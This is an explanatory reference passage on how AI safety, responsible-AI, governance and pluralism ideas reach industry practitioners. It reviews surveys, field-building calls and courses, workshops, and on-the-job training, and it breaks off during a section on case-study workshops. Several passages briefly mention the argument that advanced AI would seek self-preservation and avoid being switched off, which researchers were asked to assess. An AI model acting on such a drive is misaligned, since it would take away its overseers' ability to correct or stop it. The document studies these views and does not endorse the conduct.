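# Reaching working AI practitioners with safety, governance and pluralism ideas

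## Who AI practitioners are and what they are asked to adopt

AI practitioners are the people companies pay to build, test, manage or deploy AI systems. They include engineers, data scientists, designers and product managers. Researchers, advocates, standards bodies and governments have produced many principles, guidelines, checklists, templates, tools and standards to shape how they work. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) notes that there are now hundreds of ethics guidelines alone. Most practitioners had finished their formal education before they encountered any of this guidance. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, in which few practitioners had received formal education in ethics. To affect AI products, this guidance has to reach people who are already working.

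### The audience

Research staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, influence what a model learns, which tests it goes through before release and what the lab publishes about it. Engineers at other companies build products on finished models, such as a customer-service chatbot or a tool that summarises medical notes. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system, often one built on another company's model. The practitioner at a deployer is typically a manager who may never see any code but who picks the supplier and decides which staff may use the system and for what.

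The EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under its own name. A "downstream provider" offers a system that integrates a model, whether its own or someone else's. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. One company can fit several of these definitions. For example, a lab that sells a chatbot running on its own model is a provider of the model and a downstream provider of the chatbot.

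A practitioner's place in this chain limits what guidance they can act on. An engineer who has only bought access to a model, for example, can't follow advice to audit its training data. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, describes how developers of general-purpose models may lack the real-world user data that product companies hold, while product companies may know little about how the model they rely on was designed.

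Practitioners also differ in their motives. Champions promote responsible AI out of conviction or because it is part of their job, while non-champions have neither motive. This difference matters in experiments on developers' decisions. In the earlier studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, responsible-AI work typically began with individual advocates, so it depended on whether a team happened to have a champion.

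Unlike students, working practitioners also have no syllabus, teacher or time set aside for learning, and their release dates and managers' priorities determine what they work on. In many of the reviewed studies, practitioners had to fit fairness or privacy checks into product teams' timelines and budgets, and some said they could manage only surface-level checks as a result. They learn from colleagues and searches as a task demands. In Stack Overflow's *Continuous learning*, a summary of the programming site's survey of software developers, technical documentation was the most-used learning resource, ahead of AI tools. Although 69% of the developers had learned a new coding technique or language in the past year, practitioners mostly learn what the job needs next. A channel is the route by which guidance reaches them, whether a call, a course, a tool, a colleague or a law.

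### The ideas and what they ask for

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems that act against their developers' or users' intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. A research engineer at a frontier lab might be asked to run a dangerous-capability test before a model is released. The engineer might give one group of volunteers access to the model and another group only the internet, set both a task that resembles a step towards a biological weapon, and measure how much better the first group does. The lab's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, should then determine how the lab responds.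 Such frameworks usually consist of if-then commitments, under which the lab adds safeguards or holds the model back if the result crosses a threshold the lab set in advance.

Responsible AI is the usual industry name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability in AI products. It overlaps with AI safety, but in product companies it has mostly addressed ordinary, present harms, such as a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects more women than men. Typical requests to engineers are to compare a product's error rates across groups before launch and to write a model card, a short standard document that states a model's intended uses, test results, limits and risks.

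AI governance covers the rules and procedures, inside and outside companies, that determine who may approve an AI system, what evidence they need, and who is responsible when it fails. For example, a manager at an organization that deploys an AI system might be asked to name one employee with the authority to switch it off, and to make sure staff know whom to tell when it malfunctions.

Pluralism is the idea that AI should reflect or accommodate many legitimate sets of values rather than a single one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into three properties that an engineer could test for. A model has Overton pluralism if its response to a question covers all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive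 evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model has steerable pluralism if, when a user asks for a particular perspective, such as that of a school of ethics, its response faithfully reflects it. A model has distributional pluralism with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. For example, if 60% of a country's adults would answer yes to a survey question, a model with this property would answer yes about 60% of the time when asked repeatedly.

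These properties lead to different products. Overton pluralism is the simplest to ask of a practitioner. When a user asks a contested question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, the system should show the range of reasonable answers instead of picking one. The engineer still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and no tool can make that judgement. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn range produces false balance, where a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one.

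### Five levels of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from having heard of a checklist to having built a better product because of it. This reference separates five levels: being aware of guidance, knowing how to apply it, using it, deciding differently because of it, and producing a better outcome. The ordering is this reference's own, not an established scale. Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, knowledge and attitudes, using "attitudes" to mean how much people value the principles when these compete with speed to market or model accuracy.

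Fairness testing is a good example because researchers have studied it at several of these levels. It involves checking whether a system produces systematically different outcomes across demographic or social groups, and finding and reducing the sources of any bias. A data scientist whose model approves or rejects loan applications for a lender would be aware of fairness testing once she recognised that the model could treat groups differently and that this concerned her company. This is a minimal requirement, but some developers in the earlier studies believed that their work raised no responsible-AI issues at all.

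Knowing how to run the test is harder, because fairness has several mathematical definitions and they can disagree. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 60 from group A and 30 from group B would repay. The model approves 50 people from group A, 48 of whom would repay, and 25 from group B, 24 of whom would repay. One common metric, equal opportunity, compares approval rates among the people who would repay. The model passes because it approves 80% of them in both groups (48 of 60 and 24 of 30). Another metric, disparate impact, compares approval rates among all applicants, and here group B's rate is half of group A's (25% against 50%). The data scientist has to know which comparison suits her product and the law that applies to it. In interview studies from 2021 to 2025, practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how these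 two metrics differ. Prégent and Grinbaum saw a related gap in early pilots of their ethics training, where participants had trouble connecting an issue they had spotted with the ethics requirement it fell under.

The next level is use, when practitioners actually run the test. Many practitioners in studies published since 2023 have established in-house procedures for this, and some developers do it habitually, especially where the employer supports learning the tools. But people can use a tool without knowing how to apply it. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then cited the ones they had picked as proof that the model was fair. They would have counted as adopters in a survey that measured only whether teams run fairness tests.

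The lender's data scientist decides differently only if the test result leads to a change, such as her retraining the model or her manager postponing the launch. Practitioners often report resistance at this point, when responsible-AI work would cost the company money or delay a release. A company that runs the test, files the result and ships the same model regardless is practicing symbolic compliance, which means adopting roles, documents and reviews that satisfy a rule without changing what the company builds.

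A changed decision may still not help anyone. Participants in a 2022 study in the review tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring sensitive features such as sex. This changes the product, but a model can often infer a person's sex from other columns, such as occupation, and still treat women differently. A better outcome at the lender would mean loans for creditworthy people whom the old model refused. To establish that, someone has to compare lending decisions and repayments before and after the change, not just ask the data scientist.

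### What researchers have studied so far

Most of what we know about practitioners and guidance comes from asking practitioners. The broadest collection of this work is a review by Deng and colleagues. They searched computer-science databases and several wider ones for peer-reviewed studies of people who do responsible-AI work in industry, followed the citations in both directions, and ended with 161 papers published from 2019 to August 2025. The field is young, with two of the papers dating from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that met the inclusion criteria, so they know the field from inside but also have a stake in it.

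Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28, with a mean of about 200 respondents, and workshops of around a dozen people in 26; some papers combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments. This evidence is reasonable for judging what practitioners are aware of and what gets in their way, but poor for judging whether guidance changed a decision, since people are unreliable at explaining their own decisions, and those who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues.

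The clearest trend in the review is that awareness rose after 2022. In studies published from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before a researcher asked. In later studies, practitioners could usually explain why such issues mattered, even when they had no formal responsibility for them. Some of the evidence compares different samples. For example, a larger share of respondents considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in a 2019 one. Firmer evidence comes from a researcher who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and interviewed the same people again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, though this finding still relies on their impressions.

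Practitioners in the United States and Britain often traced their awareness to company policies and public discussion, while those in continental Europe often traced it to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The law may also explain why privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank responsible-AI concerns. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of the surveys and fairly low in the other two. In *Responsible AI in the Software Industry*, an interview study of 25 software practitioners, fairness, inclusiveness and reliability received frequent attention, and transparency and accountability somewhat less. So a practitioner who is "aware of responsible AI" may have only part of it in mind. More than 120 of the 161 papers also report that even people with responsible-AI duties often lack the expertise or training to carry them out.

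The participants are mostly Western. Deng and colleagues give two figures for the American share, stating in one place that 130 of the papers include participants from the United States and in another that about 38% of the studies recruited there. Only nine papers include anyone from Asia, so the imbalance is large on either count. Most of the studies also concern older, predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues single out frontier labs as a setting for future research and say that managers, lawyers, executives and procurement staff have had too little attention. The evidence is therefore strongest for engineers, designers and responsible-AI specialists in Western companies. There is much less about the researchers who train the most capable models and the managers who buy systems built on them, two groups that advocates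 particularly want to reach.

People who try to reach AI practitioners favour five different approaches: persuading individuals; teaching and equipping them on the job; changing the organisations that employ them; relying on law, standards and customers to convey the message; and involving the people AI affects in the work. They disagree on two factual questions. One is whether messages and training change what practitioners decide, as the first two approaches assume. The other is whether visible adoption, such as a published policy or a completed model card, means that practice has changed, which matters most to those who rely on organisations and law.

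## Persuading individual researchers and engineers

Some non-profit groups try to make AI safer by persuading individual researchers and engineers to change what they work on. They call this field-building, because they want to enlarge the field of AI safety research. The groups don't employ these people, so they rely on emails, one-to-one calls, courses, workshops and talks.

### The field-builders' case

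Field-builders argue that a small number of technical people have a large effect on how AI turns out. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, has estimated that about 2,000 people work full-time on AI safety. It believes the number has to reach 100,000 by 2030 to prevent the worst scenarios. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000. Adding 20 people to a field this small increases it by about 1%.

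On this view, experienced people count for more because they can lead projects and publish quickly. Arkose, a non-profit that held calls with machine-learning professionals from late 2023 until it closed in 2025, looked for mid-career people for this reason. In an appeal for funds, it described speeding up a professor's involvement in AI safety by one to three months as "a great outcome".

Field-builders also think that many researchers and engineers have never heard the arguments put well, and may know them only from films or social media quarrels. Someone who has read the research can answer their objections, relate the risks to their work, and point them to a job, a grant or an open problem. For example, a person who studies why image-recognition systems fail on unfamiliar pictures already has many of the skills needed to test whether a chatbot's safeguards withstand attacks. If they are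 free to choose their research topic, one good conversation could persuade them to switch.

### What AI researchers already know

The claim that researchers haven't heard the arguments is partly right. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four terms from the AI safety literature. About two-thirds of the experts were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

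| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | The challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to control and evaluate AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
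| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The rest said they knew a little. In the paper's abstract, Field overstates the gap by giving 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" predicts, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Specialist terms are often unfamiliar outside their specialism. For example, 43% of these experts knew little or nothing of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory.

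Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Surveyed experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI may also read more about it. Part of the correlation probably comes from the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample, who tend both to know the terms and to worry. The response rate was about 10%, and the people who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject or unusually hostile to it.

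Many researchers at frontier labs have heard the arguments. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs and four who had left them. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The group wasn't typical of AI researchers, because the interviewers looked for people who had published on AI that improves itself or attended workshops on it, asked them and other contacts for further names, and got 25 acceptances from 182 invitations. But it includes people whom field-builders would most like to influence, and telling them about the risk would add little.

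Their accounts suggest that their employer's position often holds them back. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the financial pressure on labs to release products. One startup founder said that withholding a model is expensive when a lab has to raise billions of dollars every year. The researchers disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines" that would trigger a strong response if a lab crossed them, but almost all supported making labs more transparent. A conversation about AI risk could still affect what these researchers do, for example by encouraging them to push for transparency inside their lab, but it would have to begin differently from a conversation with a newcomer.

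### Conversations and readings

The largest body of evidence on the effect of conversations with researchers predates ChatGPT. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Most were academics, and only three were software engineers.

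Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 accepted the first argument and 55 accepted the second. Those who disagreed often said that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing and human oversight would catch them. Although 76% had heard of AI safety, only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

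At the end of July, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it led to any new action at work. Gates didn't contact the other 11 again because they had already agreed to the release of their transcripts. Of the 86, 82 replied. Forty-two of these (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported a new action at work. Counting everyone without an answer as a "no" lowers the shares to 43% and 12% of the original 97.

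These are good response rates, and five months is a long time for the effect of a single conversation to last. But the answers are hard to interpret because the question about beliefs didn't ask which beliefs had changed or in what direction. Among people who had accepted the argument about designers' intentions, 45% reported a lasting effect. Among the others, the figure works out at about 60%. Perhaps people who disagreed found the discussion interesting, or it gave them better reasons to disagree.

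The question about action is closer to what field-builders want to know, but it was also a yes-or-no question, so a "yes" could mean a new research project or a paper mentioned to a colleague. The people who sounded keenest were the 13 researchers who told Gates that they might be interested in alignment research. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported any new action. Almost all of the 13 had said that they would first need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. The sample is small, but it is a reason not to treat enthusiasm during a conversation as a sign of what someone will do afterwards.

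The subject has also changed since 2022. Thirty of the 97 researchers said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see how the progress they knew about would lead to it. Gates therefore had to spend part of many conversations on whether the technology was possible. A caller today would spend less time on that question and more on what the researcher could do.

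Around ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot to find out which introductions to AI safety appeal to machine-learning researchers. They asked 28 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to rate a set of texts and one recorded talk on a seven-point scale for how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. A blog series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest. Gates's talk and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher, came next, ahead of pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in the AI safety community often recommend, ranked lowest.

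Researchers consistently wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear or extinction. Field notes that Steinhardt himself has described this divide between an "engineering" approach, which reasons from the problems of present systems, and a "philosophy" approach, which reasons about the limits of very advanced ones. Field-builders should therefore send technical researchers work that was written by other technical researchers and includes results.

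However, a text can be popular because it avoids the difficult part. Steinhardt's series is mostly about how larger AI systems can behave in qualitatively new ways, and discusses AI risk only in part of the last of its four posts. Gates and Burns didn't ask anyone how much a text had changed their mind. The good ratings for Gates's talk, which is about alignment and extinction risk throughout, suggest that researchers don't reject the subject. But the researchers knew that Gates was running the survey and was about to pay them, which may have raised their ratings.

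Field's survey included a better test of persuasion, because it assigned readings at random. Each expert read one short passage: an account of alignment fears by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a comparison, a *WIRED* article on AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading therefore probably doesn't change many experts' minds. The experiment didn't test whether a conversation would, and in a conversation someone can respond to a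 researcher's particular objection.

### Arkose's calls

Gates later founded Arkose, which offered this kind of conversation as a service. According to its closing announcement, Arkose emailed 200 to 500 machine-learning professionals each week, inviting them to book a call, and 2.3% responded overall. From December 2023 to June 2025 it held calls with 311 people. Calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the people had only one. Arkose's caller described catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research close to the person's expertise and suggested specific jobs, grants or ways to learn more. Arkose could then introduce the person to one of 41 expert advisers, and 114 people set goals that Arkose would check on later.

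Arkose's headline result was that 78% of the professionals who gave feedback (about 126 of 162) said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% of the 311 professionals gave feedback. The share of all 311 would be 41% if the call had no such effect on those who didn't respond, or 78% if it affected them at the same rate as those who did. The real figure is probably in between, since busy people ignore feedback forms even after useful calls.

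The low response to the invitations matters more. A thousand emails would bring in about 23 responses. Even if every response led to a call, only 9 to 18 of the thousand would say that Arkose had accelerated their involvement. Arkose's results therefore describe an unusual minority who wanted to talk about AI safety, and cold invitations to calls can't reach machine-learning professionals in general. This isn't a failure by Arkose's own standards, since it never expected most recipients to reply and an email costs almost nothing.

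The reported acceleration was modest too. In an earlier funding bid, Arkose reported feedback from 115 people. The most common answer, from 42, was that the call had sped them up by one to three months. Three reported a change of direction too large for them to quantify. Most people gave this feedback straight after the call, when they could only predict what they would do, and Gates's interviews show how poor such predictions can be. Arkose also sent a form after six months, but it had only 12 replies at the time of the bid. Five of the 12 had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. The calls were meant to produce outcomes like these, but 12 people are too few, and probably too keen, to represent the rest.

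Arkose estimated that its work cost about $1,000 a call. That comes to between about $1,300 and $2,500 for each person who reported being accelerated, depending on how one counts the half who didn't respond. The value of a call depends almost entirely on what the person does next. The calls are a bargain if one professor in a hundred moves a research group into AI safety, but probably not if they usually lead someone to apply for a job two months earlier. When asked publicly whether it had tracked career changes and publications, Arkose said that it couldn't easily share specific successes because of data privacy, and pointed to a chart of the six-month answers.

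Arkose closed because it ran out of money. A $683,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 had paid for most of its work, and Arkose had expected the money to last until May or June 2025. It applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and several smaller ones, but they turned it down with little or no explanation. Arkose suggested that funders might fear that poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety, but stressed that this was a guess. So the closure isn't evidence that the calls failed.

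Arkose listed three ways it might fail. First, it might run out of suitable people to contact. Its response rate had fallen from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director. Arkose blamed this partly on having already contacted its most promising leads and partly on the new director's time zone, which made it harder to book calls with Americans. Second, it might be asking too much of people, since changing research direction in mid-career is hard. Third, AI safety might not be short of researchers, because many of the best jobs and grants in the field already attracted strong competition. In that case, persuading more people to apply would mostly increase the competition.

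### Courses, workshops and talks

Courses give people far more time with the ideas than a 37-minute call. BlueDot Impact's online courses take 25 to 40 hours, and participants discuss the material in small groups. According to its *About us* page, BlueDot started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has now trained more than 10,000. It has raised $71 million, so funders who wouldn't support Arkose's calls have been generous to courses.

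BlueDot's staff did some of the most careful follow-up in this area, on a course in AI alignment that they ran in 2022. They accepted 342 people and judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. By early 2024, using a survey and the participants' online profiles, they had found 123 working on it more or less full-time, an increase of 105. Of those 105, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claimed only that the course had helped them get there sooner or do the job better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believed that most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course.

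BlueDot estimates that the course brought at most 20 people into the field, or 6% of participants. At the reported cost of £440 a student, that works out at about £7,500 for each of them, not counting the help given to the other 85. This would be good value if the estimate is right. But the estimate rests on what people wrote in an application form, and some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway once ChatGPT had made AI a subject of daily conversation. The share of the 108 rejected applicants who found their own way into AI safety would have been a useful comparison, but BlueDot didn't publish it.

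More recent claims are harder to judge. On its home page, BlueDot Impact states that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It doesn't define impactful roles there or explain how it counted them. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, so in some cases the grant may matter more than the course.

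Some of its other programmes produce work that outsiders can inspect. In early 2026, participants in a five-week project sprint did small pieces of safety research, which BlueDot Impact (2026) published on its blog. Ivan Wiryadi, for example, tested an existing tool that detects high-stakes conversations from a language model's internal activity, to see whether it still worked in Indonesian, a language it hadn't been trained on. The tool's accuracy score fell by only about 1%. Unlike a feedback form, a finished project shows that someone could apply the ideas, though not that they needed the sprint to do it.

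BlueDot also pays for others to organise events. By April 2026 it had made 77 small grants worth over $50,000 in total, mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical research. AI Safety Poland used one of these grants, worth $4,800, to hold meetups across the country. Hundreds of people came, and dozens of those the group referred to BlueDot went on to take a course. BlueDot-funded reading groups on testing AI models, AI governance and cybersecurity drew about 120 people a week in total. These events seem to work mainly as a way into the courses. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a more intensive format, a four-day residential programme in September 2026 at which 24 participants read about AI risks, argued for assigned positions and drafted career plans.

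Workshops reach researchers who are further along. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, holds "alignment workshops" for researchers from universities, companies and governments, often alongside a big machine-learning conference. On its *News* page, FAR.AI reports more than 150 participants in Singapore in 2025, more than 300 in San Diego just before that year's NeurIPS, and more than 200 in London in March 2026. These figures don't show whether anyone changed what they worked on. The workshops are also selective. In *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026), a newcomer who had already joined the field through a fellowship and attended the London event wrote that the bar for getting in was higher than expected.

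One before-and-after study covers a talk to an open audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments and common questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked their own. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded.

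Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had already heard. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the field-builders' belief that newcomers are the most open to persuasion. It also suggests that the same talk would do little to persuade experts, although ten are far too few to be sure.

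The study is weak evidence about AI practitioners. It surveyed a general audience that had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly everyone was already rather worried, and about half didn't answer both surveys. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. People answered right after hearing him, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody surveyed them again later. Changing someone's estimate of risk is also very different from changing what they decide at work.

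### Self-selection and the lack of a comparison group

People who take a call about AI safety, apply for a course or go to a workshop are usually already starting to take an interest. Some would have changed their work without any help, particularly in years when AI was constantly in the news. None of the calls, courses or events described here had a comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have done so.

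Arkose and BlueDot have dealt with this problem in opposite ways. Arkose sought out people with little experience of AI safety, because they were the least likely to get involved on their own, and accepted a tiny response rate. BlueDot prefers people who are already trying to get involved. It tells applicants to its introductory course on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) that it looks for people who are applying for jobs, going to events, writing or building things. It rejects more than half of applicants. This is a sensible way to fill a discussion group and produce graduates with impressive jobs, but it makes it harder to tell what the course added.

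Field-builders can fairly reply that speeding people up has some value. If AI is advancing quickly, a good researcher who starts six months earlier may do work that would otherwise have come too late. They can also say that a small non-profit has little money to study its own effects, but a useful comparison needn't be expensive. Arkose could have offered half of the people who booked a call an immediate appointment and the other half one six months later, then asked both groups just before the later calls what they had done at work. With 311 people, Arkose would probably have detected a difference as large as 15% against 5% in the share taking some new action, provided most of them answered. Medical researchers have run controlled trials of a similar method, one-to-one visits to doctors.

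### Could outreach do harm?

A bad first conversation might put a senior researcher off AI safety for years, and they might pass their low opinion of it on to students and colleagues. Arkose chose not to grow quickly, partly because it didn't want experienced professionals to see AI safety as a junior or inexpert field. It also wanted callers who understood the technical research. It acknowledged that some people had found its calls actively unhelpful, though it thought this was rare.

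Gates emailed 86 researchers months after their interviews, and 82 replied. This is the best evidence that a careful conversation doesn't repel people, but these researchers had already agreed to be interviewed. The people most likely to take offence are among the roughly 98% who didn't respond to Arkose's invitations, and nobody knows what they thought of the invitations.

Outreach could also speed up the development of more capable AI. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will soon be extremely powerful might decide to build it, or might join a frontier lab to work on safety and later move to a team that makes its models more capable. BlueDot Impact's figures can't rule this out. BlueDot names Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its graduates' employers, and both do safety research and train some of the world's most capable models. BlueDot says on its page for engineers that many of its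 graduates have moved into safety roles at such labs, but it would be more reassuring to know what they were working on two or three years later.

### The engineers this approach leaves out

Most of this evidence is about researchers. Gates and Arkose found people mainly through academic conferences, and only 16% of the experts in Field's survey worked in industry. A professor or research scientist can often change topic after a persuasive conversation, but an engineer at a product company usually can't, because a manager sets her tasks. If she becomes convinced that AI safety is important, she can try to do her present job differently or leave it.

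Field-builders mostly encourage engineers to leave their jobs in industry. BlueDot presents its technical course to software engineers as a way to move into safety work. This makes sense if the aim is to have more people working on the risks of the most advanced models, but it does nothing to improve the products these engineers were building, and it may remove the colleagues most likely to raise concerns about those products.

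BlueDot warns applicants that its courses don't cover biased hiring tools or fairness metrics, and that they aren't meant for people who want a responsible-AI framework for their product team or help with the EU's AI Act. It says it respects such work and directs these people to a professional certificate in AI governance or to training in ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It currently rejects about 75% of applicants to its course on governing frontier AI, and says most of them have applied to the wrong course and aren't bad candidates. So many of the people looking for help with AI governance want something they can use in their current job.

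## Teaching practitioners on the job and building guidance into their tools

Educators and tool-makers in responsible AI mostly serve practitioners who want to stay in their jobs and do them better, a group that field-builders leave out. These educators and tool-makers believe that many practitioners are already willing to build AI responsibly but lack the practical knowledge. An engineer may already agree that a recruitment tool should be fair, so even a good conversation about AI risk would not give her a new motive. She may still not know which applicants to compare, what data to use, or how large a difference should stop a release.

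They also argue that practitioners should get guidance while they work, in a format they already use. A data scientist, for example, should get a fairness test as code she can run, and a product manager's pre-launch checklist should include the question of whom the product could harm. People forget lessons, so a course in March may be little help with a decision in October. Guidance inside a tool might also reach people who would never sign up for an ethics course but may read a warning in software they use every day.

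The claim about missing knowledge has some support. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often lack the expertise and training for responsible-AI work. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts. They concluded that practitioners lack practical guidance built around realistic scenarios. But they recruited people through their own contacts and online forums, and about half of the survey respondents worked in software development rather than AI, so the study can't show how common the problem is.

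### How practitioners learn about responsible AI

Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of learning at work, in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*. They interviewed 16 practitioners and 24 people who had made training or learning materials for them, across 16 organisations. All 16 practitioners had some experience of responsible-AI work, and 35 of the 40 participants were in the United States. The researchers had all worked for a large technology company, and many had helped make responsible-AI tools.

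Most participants had learned about responsible AI on the job. Some had compulsory training, but many said they looked for material on their own, in company archives, research papers, books, online courses and social media. They worried about whether they could trust this material, and what they found depended on whom they followed and which words they searched for. One educator pointed out that a newcomer might not know to search for "responsible AI", because the company had used other names for it, such as "fairness" and "human-centred machine learning".

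Participants also learned from colleagues, and many of the educators were practitioners who had started answering questions while they were still learning. Learning from colleagues costs a company little and fits how engineers learn other skills. It works less well when colleagues disagree about values or when, as one participant put it, a team lead "just shuts everyone down".

The teaching tended to be computational. Educators commonly taught people to compare a model's performance across demographic groups, or to test a chatbot with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. They chose these exercises partly to appeal to engineers and partly because they are easy to mark, since a student's code either calculates an error rate correctly or doesn't. One educator had engineers reproduce a method for removing gender bias from the numbers that represent words in a language model. The educator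 worried that the engineers would leave thinking linear algebra could solve gender bias, but also thought they probably wouldn't care about it without the training.

The teaching also leaned towards procedure, such as how to use a toolkit, fill in a document or pass the company's internal review. One educator compared this to a daily team meeting held just so that people can say it happened, whether or not it led to anything. Another described employees who said they had heard of their company's AI principles but couldn't name one. Those employees had reached only awareness, the first level of adoption.

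Many educators wanted to teach practitioners how to foresee harm in a new situation, involve the people affected, and raise a concern with a manager. They thought small groups with a live instructor were best for this. Their employers wanted training that thousands of people could take alone and finish quickly, in one case in 45 minutes to an hour. Practitioners often wanted the same. Some asked educators just to tell them what the company's review required, but educators feared that doing so would encourage box-ticking.

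People who favour teaching disagree about this. An engineer with a release on Friday can't use a seminar on the history of discrimination, but one who has learned only the procedure won't notice harms it leaves out. Madaio and colleagues asked people about their learning but didn't examine their work, so the interviews can't show which kind of teaching leads to better products.

### The case-study workshops at Meta

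In *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (2025), Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues describe workshops that their group at New York University developed with Meta's responsible-AI team between autumn 2021 and spring 2023. The pilot had four one-hour sessions. About 20 people came to the first, but many had dropped out by the fourth, probably because of work. Participants asked for fewer lectures, more discussion and examples closer to their daily work.

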